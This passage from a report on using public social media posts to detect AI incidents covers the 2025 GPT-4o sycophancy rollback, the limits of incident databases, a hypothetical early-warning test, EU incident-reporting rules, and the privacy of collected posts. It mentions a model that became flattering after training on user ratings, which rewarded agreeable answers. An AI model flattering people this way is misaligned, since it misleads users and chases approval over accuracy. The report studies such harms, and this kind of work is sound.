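| 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about a day |

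It is unclear how much the public posts contributed. OpenAI says it spent the weekend watching early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", and that the problem was clear by Sunday. That account doesn't mention social media, though OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanks "everyone who's spoken up". Altman's reply shows that he had seen at least one public complaint by the day the release finished. The posts probably helped, but OpenAI might have acted just as quickly on private feedback.

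OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes may have worsened the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The public complaints were correct even though the ratings conflicted with them, which is one reason not to treat a company's satisfaction data as an independent check on what people post.

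The post of 18 April came six days before the release began, so this update can't have caused it. Perhaps the previous version already flattered people, or the complaint was one of the many that appear in any week. Someone collecting examples afterwards could easily present it as a week's early warning.

### What incident databases miss

The AI Incident Database captured only a small fraction of the incidents in the X study, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues give no figure in the main text. The database depends on news stories, and many of the incidents would never have been reported in the news because most caused little or no lasting damage.

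The comparison also needs to measure how many of the database's incidents appear in the X data. Suppose the database had 100 incidents of the same kind from those five months, and 20 of them were among the 698 from X. The database would contain 3 percent of the X incidents, but the X data would contain only 20 percent of the database's, so both sources would be missing a lot.

Monitoring social media can find more incidents without finding them sooner. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention that people first reported a failure of Replit's coding agent on X, and that the attention forced the company to update the agent. However, the study's most severe case is a lawsuit that Reuters had reported, so the posts about it may have followed the news. Testing for early warning would require knowing how long the database took to add the cases that appeared in both sources, which the researchers don't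 report.

### A fair test

To measure early warning, a monitor would have to freeze its search terms, prompts, models and alarm threshold, and then wait for alarms. It would send every alarm to an outside party on the day it was raised, so that nobody could quietly drop the embarrassing ones later.

Meanwhile, somebody who couldn't see the alarms would list the real faults, using company admissions, court records and other sources outside social media. Anthropic's dated account of the Claude faults is the kind of record needed. Both sides would agree beforehand what counts as a match, such as an alarm about the right product and the right type of failure within two weeks of the fault's start.

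Suppose such a test covers ten products for a year. There are 20 confirmed faults, and the monitor raises 40 alarms:

| Result | Number | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 12 faults | Recall of 60 percent |
| Misses | 8 faults | |
| False alarms | 28 alarms | Precision of 30 percent |
| Faults flagged before any other source | 7 faults | Early warning for 35 percent of faults |

(This assumes one alarm per detected fault.)

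Random alarms would also score some hits. Ten products over 52 weeks make 520 product-weeks, and each fault has a window of two weeks. The chance that at least one of 40 random alarms falls within a particular window is:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{520}\right)^{40}\approx 14\%$$

Random alarms would therefore detect about three of the 20 faults. Detecting 12 is much better, but with so few faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 39 to 78 percent. The test might have to run for several years, or cover more products, to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one.

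Lead time can be misleading on its own. If the seven early detections came a median of four days before the company's announcement, reporting "four days' warning" would hide the 13 faults that had none. Lead time is also easy to improve by raising more alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm for every product every day would detect every fault on its first day, but it would be useless because its alarms wouldn't distinguish faulty products from the rest.

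Some of the 28 apparent false alarms might be real harms that no company had admitted. Investigators should check a sample of them but report any confirmed harms separately, because the fixed rules are supposed to prevent anyone from deciding afterwards that an alarm was correct.

The monitor also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. For flu, the baseline was a projection from old CDC figures, and it performed better. For AI, it could be one person who reads the news and the companies' status pages each morning. If that person finds 11 of the 20 faults just as quickly, the monitor adds very little.

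A team that doesn't want to wait could run the test on old data, choosing its forums and writing its prompts using only posts from before August 2025. This would be easier but less convincing, since the researchers already know what happened next, and the language model may have been trained on text about it.

### Who can act on a signal

Disaster responders have often been unable to use the posts that filters gave them. In 2018, Zade and colleagues argued for judging posts by whether a particular responder can act on them, rather than by whether they add to the general picture. Many posts fail that standard because, like the urgent requests described earlier, they leave out information the responder needs.

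With AI harms, the person who can fix the problem is often not the person who sees the post:

| Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Check logs, restore an earlier version, warn users | Product, version, date, and how to reproduce the fault |
| Business that uses the system | Cut off its access to files or payments | What the system did, and what permissions it had |
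| Regulator | Demand records or require a fix | How serious the harm is, and which company is responsible |
| Support group or clinic | Help the person affected | How to reach the person, with their agreement |

A report that "complaints about agents are up 40 percent" doesn't give its recipients enough to act on. Rowe and colleagues suggest that product safety teams run their method on forums about the teams' own products and concentrate testing on the fastest-growing complaints. The results would then at least reach someone who can change the product. An outside monitor would need a named contact at each company and a record of what the company did with each alarm.

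How much evidence is enough depends on what acting would cost. If $p$ is the probability that the signal is real, $B$ is the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and $C$ is the cost of acting, then acting makes sense when:

$$p>\frac{C}{B}$$

Asking a developer to search its logs might cost $500 and prevent $50,000 of damage if the claim is true, so a 1 percent chance that it is true would justify asking. Withdrawing a popular product for a day might cost $1 million and prevent $2 million of damage, which would require a 50 percent chance. A monitor can therefore send the developer a claim with the lowest evidence grade as a question, but it needs much better evidence to ask for a withdrawal.

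OpenAI followed a similar order in April 2025, changing the model's instructions on Sunday night and replacing the model on Monday. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe possible government responses ranging from a meeting with the developer to the use of emergency powers.

### The EU code of practice

Measure 9.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists social media posts among the sources that developers can review to find serious incidents. This part of the code is for companies whose models the EU considers powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

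The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the incident-reporting requirements for companies that sign the code. These companies must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. They must also notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Each report must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Public posts might help identify the harm, the people affected and perhaps the chain of events, but the root cause usually has to come from the company's records.

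Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the earliest date the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules, so there has been little time to see how the rules work.

The EU's AI Act sets a high threshold for a serious incident. It must lead to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single deleted folder probably wouldn't qualify, nor would a chatbot that overcharged a million people by $2 each. Most of what the two 2026 studies found would therefore not have to be reported, however many people posted about it.

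The deadlines may also be too long for an emergency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that responders could need information within hours or even minutes. Public posts could help then, if someone is monitoring them and can verify them quickly.

A company that searches hard for incidents will find more that it has to report, which gives it a reason not to search hard. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to make companies less afraid of reporting by saying that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The law firm adds that the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so the company needs to keep records beforehand. An outside monitor that alerts a company within a day could at least give it a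 chance to save the logs.

### Reporting directly

The drug studies suggest that direct reports can be a better source than public posts. VigiBase outperformed Twitter and Facebook on both lists, probably because people who file a report have a specific drug and reaction in mind. AI companies and regulators could collect similar reports, but each channel has its own weaknesses:

| Channel | Main advantage | Main weakness |
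|---|---|---|
| Public post | Outsiders can see it without the company's help | Often lacks the version, date or full conversation |
| Rating button | Attached to the exact answer | Gives no reason, and may reward flattery |
| Company's report form | Staff can match it to the logs | The company decides what to do and what to publish |
| Independent report form | Asks about every company's products in the same way | People have to know that it exists |

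An independent form would suit harms that people don't want to discuss in public. The Human Line Project has one, with separate questions for relatives. A form can also include a question about whether the harm has actually happened. But like a search of posts, it will miss anyone who doesn't realise that an AI system was involved.

The two approaches can work together. A monitor could reply to a promising post with a link to a short form that asks for the product, the version, the date and an original record. If people responded for a fifth of the 698 incidents in the X study, that would give fuller accounts of about 140. Rowe and colleagues say their software can also process support tickets and app reviews, so a company could use the same categories to compare private complaints with public ones.

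Public posts would be useful even if the direct channels worked well. Outsiders can use them to check whether a company is ignoring a problem, and the posts can come from people who have never used the product and may have no access to its feedback button.

### Consent, deletion and paraphrasing

People who post in public don't necessarily expect researchers to collect what they write. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that posting publicly doesn't imply consent to research. They rely on a consensus among university ethics boards that studies of public, pseudonymous data don't need a full review if the data contains nothing that identifies anyone.

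Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the people in their study chose to share their transcripts to raise concerns, and treat the posts as something like requests for peer review. That view is reasonable for a programmer who posts an agent's log to warn others, but it would be harder to justify for someone who describes intrusive thoughts on Reddit. A relative who posts about somebody else's delusions raises a further problem, because the person with the delusions hasn't agreed to anything.

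The two studies made opposite choices about letting readers check the evidence. The X study's published tables link to individual posts, so a reader can find the author with one click. Rowe and colleagues are releasing only summaries, and they paraphrased even the passages in their paper that look like quotations.

Paraphrasing protects people but loses some accuracy. Two researchers compared 100 of the summaries with the original posts and judged that 93 described a harm that appeared in the post. If the same rate applied to all 575,000, about 40,000 summaries would describe a harm that wasn't in the original post. A paraphrase also may not hide someone from people who know them. A worker who describes a colleague pasting 200 customer records into a chatbot could still be recognisable to everyone in the office. A monitor could keep the original posts unpublished in a restricted archive for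 approved researchers to check.

A monitor also needs a rule for posts that users later delete. Before publishing anything about a post, it could check whether the post still exists and erase the stored copy if it doesn't. It could keep the daily totals without the text, so that deletions don't make past months appear to have had fewer harms.

Some posts will suggest that a person is in immediate danger. Removing usernames at the start protects the authors but prevents anyone from contacting them. A monitoring team could instead replace usernames with codes and keep the key in a separate file, which one trained person could open in an emergency. The team would have to decide in advance what counts as an emergency, whom that person should call, and how soon to delete the key.
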